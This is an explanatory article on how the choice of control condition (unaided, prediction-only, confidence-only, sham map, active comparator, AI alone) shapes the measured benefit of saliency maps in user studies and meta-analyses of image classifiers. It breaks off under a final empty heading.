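# How the choice of control condition affects the measured benefit of saliency maps

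## What is a saliency map study, and what is it compared with?

A saliency map is a picture, shown over or beside an image, that marks the areas that most influenced an AI's output. Saliency maps are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand how AI models work. They usually accompany image classifiers, models that assign an image to a category such as "cat" or "fracture". To test whether the maps are useful, researchers run user studies in which people do a task with a map, and compare their performance with performance in a control condition. The same performance with a map can count as a large benefit, a small one or none, depending on the control condition. Most of these studies date from 2018 to 2024 and used image classifiers that are old by the standards of 2026.

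### From an image to a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method of that name, which has since become the most common way of making saliency maps. The paper illustrates it with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for the label "tiger cat" was bright over the cat, while the map for "boxer", computed from the same photograph and the same network, was bright over the dog. A map therefore explains one label for one image. It does not show which features of the bright area counted towards the label, such as the cat's stripes, ears or outline.

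Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids (14 by 14 cells in some of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used). Each grid records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. For every cell, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the label's score, which is how much the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches and colours the result to make a map the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs because the grids are so small.

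*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients, which assigns each pixel a share of the model's score. The method starts from a black image, brightens it step by step into the real one, and averages each pixel's gradient over the steps. Multiplying this average by the pixel's total change in value gives the pixel's share, and the shares add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the black image. The method uses intermediate images because a score can level off, so a pixel's gradient may be zero at the finished photograph even though the pixel raised the score earlier. Sundararajan and colleagues call the black image the "baseline", which is unrelated to the baseline groups in user studies.

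### A typical user study

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a typical saliency map study. They recruited members of the public through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each person to one kind of aid for the whole session. After five practice questions with feedback, each participant answered 40 yes/no questions about whether a classifier's top-ranked label for a photograph was right. The screen showed the photograph, the label, and the classifier's confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly it favours that label. Some groups also saw a saliency map.

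Ten of the 40 questions were easy checks used to screen out careless participants, and the outcome was the percentage of correct answers on the other 30. After screening, 161 people remained in the experiment with everyday photographs and 159 in a second one with dog breeds. For each experiment, the researchers picked 450 images, 300 of which the classifier got wrong. Half of those 300 were adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Participants therefore saw far more AI errors than they would in ordinary use. This makes it easier to see whether an aid helps people catch errors, but it also means that the raw percentages apply to this set of images and not to everyday performance.

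Random assignment makes the groups of participants differ, on average, only in what appears on their screens, so a gap in mean accuracy too large to be due to chance must be caused by what they saw. Some researchers instead have the same people work under several conditions, which removes differences between people but introduces effects of practice and fatigue.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies. In at least 61.8% of them the participants were laypeople, and 77.9% measured accuracy. Fewer measured how long people took or how often they agreed with the AI. Agreement needs careful interpretation because accepting a wrong answer from the AI (over-reliance) raises it as much as accepting a correct one.

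### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

Müller sorts the tasks in these studies by where they direct people's attention. An AI-focused task is about the model, such as predicting its output or finding out whether it has a bias. An image-focused task is about the image, such as naming the bird or finding the tumour.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) provides a clear example of an AI-focused task. In its experiment, 64 participants predicted whether a network would recognise the cat or the horse in a new photograph. They first studied 12 similar photographs, including some the network had got right and some it had got wrong. Half the participants saw saliency maps beside those 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the network did,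 even when the network was wrong.

The type of task limits which comparisons are possible. In an image-focused task, the AI's answer is a hint that researchers can show or withhold. In a task like that of Alqaraawi and colleagues, people have to guess the AI's answer, so showing it would give away the solution, and the natural control group studies the same examples without maps. Some tasks are borderline. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people judge whether a classifier's label is right, which requires knowledge of birds and dogs and also a sense of when the classifier fails. Müller counts this task as image-focused.

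### The comparators

The control condition, or comparator, is the condition against which researchers compare the group that sees the saliency map. No study of usefulness can do without one. As Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, point out, a performance score for an explanation only gains meaning next to the scores of the alternatives. These are the comparators in use:

| Comparator | What it consists of | What a lead over it indicates |
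|---|---|---|
| Chance | Random guessing: 50% correct with two possible answers, 25% with four | People got something useful from the screen or from their own knowledge |
| Unaided control | People do the task with no AI help | The whole package of AI answer, map and any score helps |
| Prediction-only control | People see the AI's answer but no confidence score and no explanation | The map helps, or the score does if the map group also sees one |
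| Confidence-only control | People see the AI's answer and its confidence score but no explanation | The map adds something to answer and score |
| Sham map | People see a map that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model | The map's information helps, and not just its presence |
| Active comparator | People get another kind of explanation or aid | The map is better than that alternative |
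| AI alone | The accuracy of the AI with no person involved, used as a reference value | A person with the map does better than the AI would without the person |

The name "confidence-only" is slightly misleading, since people in that group always see the AI's answer as well. Sham maps come in several kinds. Nguyen and colleagues used a separate network that highlights the most conspicuous object in a photograph without reference to the classifier. Such a map gives information about the image but not about the classifier, so it could still help a person who had overlooked the object. A map with randomly placed highlights would not provide that help.

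In the same experiment, the active comparator was the three training photographs from the category the AI had named that most resembled the photograph in question. Participants had to accept or reject the AI's label, but a classifier on its own only produces labels. To get a reference value for AI alone, the researchers therefore accepted each label if its confidence score reached a threshold (0.55 for the everyday photographs, 0.50 for the dogs) and rejected it otherwise. A different rule would have given a different reference value.

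A study can also compare saliency maps only with one another. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, assigned each of 166 people to one of three map types and had them estimate a classifier's accuracy. This design can rank the three types, but it cannot show whether any of them is better than no map, because every participant had one.

Clinical and psychological researchers have been choosing controls for much longer, and their vocabulary is useful here:

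- **No-treatment control:** participants receive no treatment during the trial.
- **Waiting list:** participants receive no treatment during the trial but know that they will get it afterwards.
- **Usual care:** participants receive whatever care patients like them ordinarily get.
- **Placebo:** participants receive an imitation of the treatment that lacks its supposedly effective ingredient.
- **Active comparator:** participants receive another treatment that researchers expect to work.

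The unaided control resembles a no-treatment control, and the sham map resembles a placebo, though how closely is debatable.

### Two meanings of "no explanation"

Many papers report whether maps beat a "no explanation" condition, which can mean either that people worked without any AI or that they saw the AI's output without the map. Nguyen and colleagues describe one of their groups as having no explanations, but that group saw the AI's label and confidence score, so it is a confidence-only control. A reader who took it for an unaided group would misjudge what the comparison tests.

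Careful researchers keep these two comparisons separate. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an experiment with non-image data, tested whether explained predictions lead to better decisions than unexplained predictions and than no prediction. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments on all kinds of explanation and ran separate analyses against unaided people (4,589 participants) and against people who had the AI's output without an explanation (7,706 participants). Combining the two comparisons would have produced an average with no clear meaning.

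### The measured benefit and its steps

The measured benefit is the average performance with the map minus the average performance in the chosen control condition. For a control condition c:

D(c) = mean(map) − mean(c)

Suppose that the map group sees the AI's answer, its confidence score and the map. Its lead over unaided people then splits into three steps, one for each thing added to the screen:

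D(unaided) = [mean(prediction) − mean(unaided)] + [mean(confidence) − mean(prediction)] + [mean(map) − mean(confidence)]

"Prediction" and "confidence" stand for the prediction-only and confidence-only controls. The equation holds whatever the results are, because the middle terms cancel. Only the last difference measures what the map adds.

In this invented example, people get 70% of the answers right unaided, 78% with the prediction, 80% with the prediction and its confidence score, and 80% with the prediction, confidence score and map.

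| Control condition (invented numbers) | Accuracy in the control | Accuracy with the map | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Prediction-only | 78% | 80% | 2 points |
| Confidence-only | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Three research teams could each truthfully report a different row of this table and appear to disagree about whether saliency maps work. Of the 10 points, 8 come from the prediction, 2 from the confidence score and none from the map.

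Real data can show the same pattern. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 students to pick the missing panel in visual puzzles. The students answered each puzzle three times: first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was a saliency map in one half of the session and a written rationale in the other. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. The total gain of 11.8 points combines a 12.8-point rise after the AI's answer with a 1.0-point drop, well within chance variation, after the explanation. The sample is small and the 1.0-point figure mixes maps with text, so it is weak evidence about maps in particular. Part of the first gain may also come from having a second try at the puzzle.

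The averages can be compared only if they come from the same task, the same images and comparable people. Subtracting one study's prediction-only result from another study's map result would mix the effect of the map with every other difference between the two experiments.

The size of a step also depends on the order in which the aids are added. Suppose another invented group sees the prediction and the map but no confidence score, and also reaches 80%. The map then adds 2 points for people who have only the prediction and nothing for people who already have the score, because either aid lifts people to 80% and having both lifts them no further. To detect such an overlap, researchers have to vary the two aids independently. Alqaraawi and colleagues did this in their experiment with cats and horses, where one group saw neither maps nor scores, one saw only maps, one saw only scores and one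 saw both.

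## What did a review of 68 studies find about comparison conditions?

In a review of 68 user studies, Müller found that saliency maps tended to appear useful when compared with weak controls, such as random guessing, and usually did worse than strong ones, such as other kinds of explanation. This pattern is expected if the control condition affects the measured benefit. But the studies also differ in their tasks, images and participants, so the review cannot show how much of the variation in results was due to the controls. Meta-analyses, which pool the numerical results of many experiments, also provide evidence, but they cover explanations of all kinds, not only saliency maps.

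### How Müller found and coded the studies

Müller's review covers 68 studies from 52 publications and records 70 characteristics of each study, including the task, the controls and the results. Müller searched Google Scholar and three smaller databases in February 2024, but keyword searches missed many relevant papers because their abstracts often did not mention a user study. The systematic search produced only 14 of the 52 publications, while the reference lists of papers already in the collection produced 16. A peer-reviewed version of the review appeared in 2025.

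A study qualified if it used real saliency maps from a real neural network, measured people's performance and included some kind of comparison. Müller left out several experiments on target detection, the task of finding something in an image, because those experiments could not separate the benefit of the map from that of the AI's advice. But this excluded the task in which maps perhaps have the best chance of helping. Older research on visual inspection consistently found that people do better when a system correctly highlights the relevant area.

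Müller did not exclude studies for poor quality. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, counting those that only stated in words whether a difference was significant. In the rest, a "benefit" or a "null effect" may be only a comparison of raw averages. Müller notes that even a simple requirement to report a statistical analysis would have removed almost half the studies, and that most of the 68 raise some methodological concern.

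### Benefits, costs and null effects

Müller counted 47 studies that compared maps with a baseline without explanations. Of these, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% a negative effect and 70.2% a null effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study counts once for each kind of result it contains. An experiment by Sayres and colleagues (2019), for example, counts as all three. Doctors graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and the maps made them more accurate when the disease was present, less accurate when it was absent, and no more accurate overall.

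The 55.3% is therefore not the share of studies in which maps worked. Müller's list of the individual studies marks 49 as having a result against a baseline, two more than the text reports. Of these, 27 have mixed results, nine have only benefits, 12 have only null effects and one has only a cost.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many studies had a baseline without explanations. The figure is 47 of 68 (69.1%) where it reports results, but 38 of 68 (55.9%) where it describes the experimental designs. The larger figure probably includes studies that compared performance with chance and had no group without explanations. Six experiments in the list seem to be of this kind, and all are marked as benefits. Excluding them leaves 43 studies, of which 22 (51.2%) found a benefit.

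### Results for each comparator

Random guessing is the weakest control. People with saliency maps usually did better than chance, but no study that used this control found above-chance performance in every condition.

When people classified images with the maps in front of them, Müller found a general benefit only in studies that used chance as the control. In one of these studies, the candidate answers had neutral names such as "class 1", so participants had only the maps to guide their choice. The eye-disease experiment showed a benefit for some of its images. Maps also helped in two other kinds of image-focused task. People who saw them while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test, and one of three types of map helped experienced chess players choose their moves.

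In principle, substitute maps are a stronger control than chance. Colin and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict a classifier's answers and gave some of them maps of generally eye-catching areas, computed without the classifier. These people did worse than people with no map, so the real maps' lead over the substitutes was larger than their lead over no map, and part of it came from the harm the substitutes did. In image classification, Nguyen and colleagues found no such advantage for real maps.

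Six publications compared maps with the AI's confidence score. Müller lists gains from adding a map in three of them. Two of these used AI-focused tasks, and the third was the eye-disease experiment, which found both gains and losses. The other three publications found no gain in accuracy.

Plain saliency maps did worst when compared with extended maps and other kinds of explanation. Of the 25 studies with such a comparison, the plain map did worse in 19 (76.0%) and better in four. The alternatives that did better than the plain map included sets of similar example images and "trees" of maps that show how different areas affect the AI's confidence.

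There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, as Müller points out, researchers often run such experiments to promote a new method, and the plain map is the control it is expected to beat. Second, many of the competing methods are a plain map with something added, so their advantage measures what the addition contributes. The plain map could still be better than no map.

In most studies that compared people using saliency maps with the AI alone, the people did no better or the results were mixed. In the few studies where they did better, it is unclear whether the maps were the reason, because people improved by similar amounts without maps or with deliberately uninformative ones.

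### Why the pattern is only suggestive

Müller's method, which statisticians call vote counting, gives a large effect the same weight as a tiny one and treats a failure to detect an effect as evidence of no effect. Suppose maps raised accuracy by 3 points in each of ten experiments, but each experiment was so small that it had only a 30% chance of detecting the gain. On average, seven of the ten would miss the gain and count as null results, even though the maps helped in all of them. Vote counting can also overstate the benefit of maps, since a study with many conditions is more likely to find at least one benefit by chance. Müller warns against overinterpreting the percentages because they show only that an effect occurred somewhere in a study, not how strong or consistent it was.

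The type of task is a more serious problem for conclusions about controls. In Müller's list, 21 of the 32 AI-focused studies with a baseline found a benefit, compared with 5 of the 15 image-focused ones. If AI-focused studies also tend to use different controls, a difference between tasks will look like a difference between controls. The results for confidence scores may be an example, since two of the three gains came from AI-focused tasks.

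The classification of tasks is open to dispute. Müller classifies one team's task as AI-focused but a very similar borderline task, by Nguyen and colleagues, as image-focused.

The measured benefit of saliency maps also depends on how many of the test images the AI gets wrong. In AI-focused tasks, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, by alerting people to its mistakes, while in image-focused tasks they mostly helped when it was right. A set of images with many AI errors will therefore make maps look more helpful in AI-focused tasks and less helpful in image-focused ones, whatever the control condition.

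### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis avoids the main weakness of vote counting because it takes the size and precision of each effect into account. The studies measure performance on different scales, so the analysts convert each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

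*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles, and Haag later pooled experiments from 27 articles. Two other analyses cover people working with AI in general, with or without explanations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and *AutoAnalysis* (same authors, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

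| Meta-analysis | Compared with unaided people | Compared with AI advice without explanations | Compared with the better of person alone and AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | – |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | – | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | – | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

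All four analyses found a medium-sized gain over unaided people. In the two that isolated the effect of explanations, adding them to AI advice produced a gain close to zero. The result from Schemmer and colleagues does not rule out a benefit from explanations, since its confidence interval reaches 0.30. They also estimated that the true effect in another study might fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could help or harm considerably depending on the setting.

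The 0.52 left after subtracting 0.07 from 0.59 is not a reliable estimate of the effect of the AI's advice, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments. The first is based on 33 comparisons with 5,083 participants and the second on only 11 comparisons with 999 observations. A single experiment with all three groups gives a clearer answer. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* found that people tended to decide more accurately with an AI prediction than without one, but it found no conclusive evidence that an explanation improved their decisions further.

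The analysis by Schemmer and colleagues provides little evidence about saliency maps in particular, because only two of its datasets consist of images. The experiment on one tested explanations by example and by rule, and the experiment on the other tested a certainty score. Schemmer and colleagues count such scores as explanations, so their estimate of 0.07 partly measures the benefit of seeing the AI's confidence.

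Haag's larger analysis comes closer. For feature attribution, the family of explanations that includes saliency maps, the gain over AI advice without explanations was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), not significantly different from the gains for other kinds of explanation. Only some of the control groups saw confidence scores, so the estimate again combines two steps. Haag also left out experiments in which people predict a model's output, which excluded most of the AI-focused tasks in which Müller found maps most useful.

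Study quality affected Haag's results too. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall estimate fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Müller's review has no quality threshold, so it may also overstate the benefits of maps. No meta-analysis published by late 2026 appears to have pooled saliency map studies on images separately, so Haag's 0.11 is the nearest available figure.

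### Can people with explanations improve on the AI alone?

The last column of the table uses a much stricter standard, under which a person and an AI together must do better than whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time. With the advice, people did 14 percentage points better than they did alone, but 4 points worse than the AI alone. In another experiment, with pictures of birds, people reached 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, which is better than either alone.

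These two cases match the wider pattern in the 2024 analysis. People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (effect size 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Including an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference.

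In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, by contrast, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people. The analysis compared experiments that had explanations with experiments that did not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory. It also concerns generative AI, so it is at best indirect evidence about saliency maps for image classifiers.

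Fok and Weld, in a 2023 review that Müller discusses, suggest why explanations so seldom help people do better than the AI. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. To do better than the AI, people have to reject only its wrong answers, so they need a way to identify them. If an AI reports a crack in a machine part and highlights the spot, an inspector can look there and check. If it names a species of bird and highlights the wing, the highlight doesn't help a person who doesn't know what that species' wing looks like to judge the answer.

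Several of Müller's findings support this argument. In three publications where maps did not help people deal with the AI's errors, the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers, so people could not use them to tell the two apart. Müller and two colleagues also used simulated maps in a visual quality control experiment where people had to find faults. People did worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation, so location clearly mattered in that task, as the argument would predict.

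The argument applies to people who take advice from an AI, not to every use of a saliency map. A developer may learn from a map that a classifier relies on the background of its images, even when all its answers are correct. People's ability to verify an answer may also depend on their experience, not only on the explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, found that explanations were associated with better results than either people or the AI achieved alone when participants also learned whether their answers were right. Without such feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. People may need to see how the AI's explanations relate to its mistakes before they can use them to check an answer. The reanalysis again compares different experiments, so researchers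 would have to vary explanations and feedback independently to test this idea.

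## What changes when the same maps are compared with several controls in one experiment?

The measured benefit of a saliency map can shrink from large to nothing when only the control condition changes. Müller's review could not isolate this effect, but two experiments can, because they test the same maps against several controls. One is from 2020, on guessing ages, and the other is from 2021, on checking a classifier's labels. The 2021 experiment also shows that the mix of test images can matter as much as the control. With a different mix, the same map goes from doing worse than a control to doing better.

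### Guessing ages from faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to guess ages from photographs of faces. They randomly assigned participants to 13 conditions, with about 83 people and 830 guesses in each. They measured the average error in years, so the measured benefit of the maps is the control group's error minus the map group's error.

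Everyone who saw a prediction saw one from the same neural network. The real maps, which Chu and colleagues made with Integrated Gradients, mostly highlighted the area around the eyes, lines on the face, and the nose and mouth. Other participants saw one of two kinds of faulty map:

- **Flawed-model map:** the researchers trained another network on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. This network learned to use the background, and its maps often highlighted it.
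- **Random map:** a computer placed coloured blobs near the edge of the photograph, whatever the photograph showed.

Both kinds of faulty map appeared beside predictions from the good network, so any difference between the map groups comes from the maps and not from the quality of the predictions.

Two other groups saw no map but got the prediction in a different form. One saw a range of ages, which was wider when the network was less certain. The other saw the usual prediction from a friendly robot called Pat, whom the instructions described as a fallible teammate.

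### One map, seven controls

People who saw the prediction and the real map were wrong by 8.0 years on average. The table shows the average error in each control minus this figure. The intervals for these differences are approximate because they combine the intervals Chu and colleagues give for each average as if the averages were independent.

| Control condition | Mean error (years) | Measured benefit of the real map (years) | Approximate 95% interval | Significant? |
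|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes |
| AI alone | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 to 1.0 | No test reported |
| Prediction-only | 8.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 | No |
| Flawed-model map | 8.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.2 | No |
| Random map | 8.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 to 1.4 | No |
| Prediction as a range | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 to 0.7 | No |
| Friendly persona | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 to 0.7 | No |

People with the real map made errors a fifth smaller than those of unaided people, but did no better than people who got the prediction from a cartoon robot.

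The prediction accounts for 1.6 of the 2.0 years, reducing the error from 10.0 to 8.4, and the map reduced it by another 0.4. Chu and colleagues also estimated the effects with a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and between photographs. In that analysis, the prediction alone reduced the error by 1.8 years and the prediction with the real map reduced it by 2.2, so the map again added 0.4 years to the improvement.

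Chu and colleagues calculated that they had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. A benefit that large over the prediction alone is therefore unlikely, but one of 0.4 years could have gone undetected. The true chance of detection was probably lower than they calculated, because their calculation counts guesses, and ten guesses from one person provide less information than ten from ten people.

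Another comparison helps show how much of the variation is noise. Most participants who saw predictions also read a statement about the network's accuracy. One group saw random maps without this statement, and its average error was 8.0 years, compared with 8.7 for the group that saw random maps with the statement. Measured against the group without the statement, the real map's benefit falls from 0.7 years to 0.0. Chu and colleagues found no significant effect of hiding the statement, so the gap between the two random-map groups may well be chance. If chance can move averages by 0.7 years, the differences among the groups that saw a prediction are too small to rank the aids.

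### Maps without predictions

Another group saw the real map but not the prediction, which makes it possible to check whether the two aids overlap:

| | Without the map | With the real map | Gain from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the prediction** | 10.0 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| **With the prediction** | 8.4 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| **Gain from the prediction** | 1.6 | 1.7 | |

The map's gain is almost the same in both rows, so the order in which the aids are added hardly matters. Neither gain was significant.

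General advice seems to have helped more than individual maps. One group looked at a grid of example maps before starting, and with every photograph they saw a reminder of the facial areas that mattered most to the network. They saw no predictions and no map for the photograph itself. Their error was 9.4 years, and in the adjusted analysis they did significantly better than unaided people. Chu and colleagues do not report a direct test against the group that saw individual maps, so it is unclear whether the advice was better.

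### Why the quality of the map made so little difference

After the task, participants rated how easy to understand and how reasonable the maps were, in a single question on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.37 for the real maps, 5.05 for the flawed-model maps and 4.71 for the random ones. People thus rated blobs at the edge of a photograph only slightly lower than highlights on the face. But because the question combined two qualities, a participant could have rated a random map highly for being easy to read without thinking that it made sense.

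Some participants did notice the faults, and one described the flawed-model maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". But many who saw random maps wrote that they mainly considered whether the predicted age seemed plausible. If people judge the prediction directly, the location of the highlights makes little difference.

Their guesses support this reading. As an indicator of trust, Chu and colleagues measured how far each guess was from the network's prediction. Compared with the guesses of people who saw only the prediction, guesses were 0.4 years closer to it with real maps and 0.5 years further from it with either kind of faulty map, but none of these differences was significant.

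The real maps did not protect people from bad predictions either. When the human guess was better than average and the network's prediction was worse than average, seeing the prediction increased people's error by 1.1 years compared with unaided guessing, both when it was shown alone and when it was shown with the real map.

### A similar result from 2026

In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten visual puzzles each. The unaided group got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a saliency map, a written rationale or the AI's probabilities for all the options. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

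The saliency map's measured benefit was at least 28.9 points against unaided students, but at most 7.0 points against any other group that saw the AI's answer. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so the map group scored at most half a point higher than the AI.

The large gap is convincing, but the small ones are hard to interpret because the groups saw different puzzles and answers from different AI models. Also, with only 20 students in each group, even a sizeable benefit from the map could have gone undetected.

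### Checking a classifier's labels

Nguyen and colleagues had no unaided group, so their experiments measure only what an aid adds to the AI's label and confidence score. The everyday photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 categories, and the dog photographs came from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. They used the same classifier for both.

Besides Grad-CAM, the researchers tested Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. The object-detector map is the sham map that ignores the classifier, and the nearest examples are the three similar training photographs. The table gives each group's average accuracy. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much participants within the group differed.

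| What people saw with the label and confidence score | Everyday photographs (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (confidence-only) | 72.44 (8.25) | 61.71 (11.39) |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 (8.11) | 60.56 (9.27) |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85 (6.88) | 56.67 (10.57) |
| Object-detector map | 72.06 (7.63) | 61.67 (10.87) |
| Nearest training examples | 76.08 (5.86) | 57.20 (10.58) |

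People with Grad-CAM maps did 0.14 points better than the confidence-only group on everyday photographs and 1.15 points worse on dogs. Compared with the group that saw the nearest examples, they did 3.50 points worse on everyday photographs and 3.36 points better on dogs. The measured benefit of the maps therefore depends on the control, and whether they help more than nearest examples depends on the images.

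Most of these differences are too small for groups of this size to establish. On everyday photographs, 31 people used Grad-CAM and 30 were in the confidence-only group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from one repetition of the experiment to another, is:

√(8.11²/31 + 8.25²/30) ≈ 2.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.1 points, in each direction, so the measured benefit is 0.14 ± 4.1 points. This result is consistent with the map helping by about 4 points, harming by about 4 points or having no effect.

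The same calculation for the other contrasts gives these results:

| Grad-CAM compared with | Everyday photographs (points) | Dog breeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-only | 0.1 ± 4.1 | −1.2 ± 5.0 |
| Object-detector map | 0.5 ± 3.8 | −1.1 ± 5.0 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | −1.3 ± 3.7 | 3.9 ± 5.0 |
| Nearest training examples | −3.5 ± 3.5 | 3.4 ± 5.0 |

Only the deficit against nearest examples on everyday photographs is as large as its margin of error. Nguyen and colleagues found this deficit significant using a test that compares the ranks of individual scores instead of the averages. The people shown nearest examples also did significantly better than those shown object-detector maps.

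On dogs, the nearest examples and Extremal Perturbation both led to significantly worse results than the confidence score alone or the object-detector map. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from any other condition on dogs. Five groups make ten pairs in each experiment, so there is a substantial chance that at least one pair would appear to differ by luck.

The reversal between the two experiments is somewhat better supported than the individual results. The difference between Grad-CAM and the nearest examples changed by 6.9 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. If the classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets show people that the plumage is wrong. But if it mistakes one dog breed for a similar one, the three photographs look right to anyone who doesn't know dogs well, so people accept the wrong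 label.

The researchers repeated the comparison on everyday photographs with 11 machine learning experts. The five who used Grad-CAM got 68.0% right, and the six who used the nearest examples got 76.7%. Like the laypeople, the experts scored higher with the nearest examples, but with so few experts the gap has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### The same answers with a natural mix of images

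Because the test images contained so many AI errors, Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do in ordinary use. They set aside the adversarial images, which they had altered to fool the classifier, and gave the remaining answers new weights. They had sorted the unaltered images into six bins of 50, according to whether the classifier was right and how well its confidence matched the result:

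- **Easy:** right with a confidence of at least 0.8, or wrong with a confidence below 0.3.
- **Medium:** right or wrong with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6.
- **Hard:** right with a confidence below 0.3, or wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8.

A group's estimated accuracy on the natural mix is the average of its accuracies in the six bins, weighted by each bin's share of the original collection. The appendix to the 2021 paper gives these shares. Easy images with correct labels make up a sixth of the unaltered images in the experiment, but 67.8% of the natural mix for everyday photographs and 70.9% for dogs.

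With these weights, accuracy on everyday photographs was 84.79% in the confidence-only group and 88.77% in the best map group, which was the one with Grad-CAM. The map's benefit over the confidence score thus rose from 0.14 to 3.98 points, although the participants and the maps were the same. The other contrasts changed as well:

| Grad-CAM compared with | Everyday, experiment's mix | Everyday, natural mix | Dogs, experiment's mix | Dogs, natural mix |
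|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-only | +0.1 | +4.0 | −1.2 | +3.3 |
| Object-detector map | +0.5 | +1.8 | −1.1 | +4.7 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | −1.3 | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Nearest training examples | −3.5 | +0.6 | +3.4 | −3.1 |

The sign changes in five of the eight contrasts. Against the nearest examples, it changes in both experiments, so the ranking of the two explanations reverses for both everyday photographs and dogs.

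This happens because aids affect how readily people accept the AI's label, and accepting it more readily improves accuracy only when the label is right. The effect is clearest with the object-detector map. On unaltered dog images, people with Grad-CAM were 6.7 points more accurate than people with object-detector maps when the classifier was right, and 6.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. The two maps would therefore tie if half the labels were right, while Grad-CAM would lead if more were right and fall behind if fewer were. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the object-detector maps, which led people to reject more labels, including wrong ones.

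The larger benefit on the natural mix is also less certain than it looks. Almost all of the 3.98-point benefit comes from easy, correctly labelled photographs, where accuracy was 98.0% with Grad-CAM and 92.2% with the confidence score alone. Each group gave only about 100 answers on these photographs, so the difference is roughly two mistakes versus eight. Even if we treat every answer as independent, the margin of error for the whole benefit is about 4.4 points, so the true benefit in ordinary use could be considerable or zero.

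### What the AI scores alone

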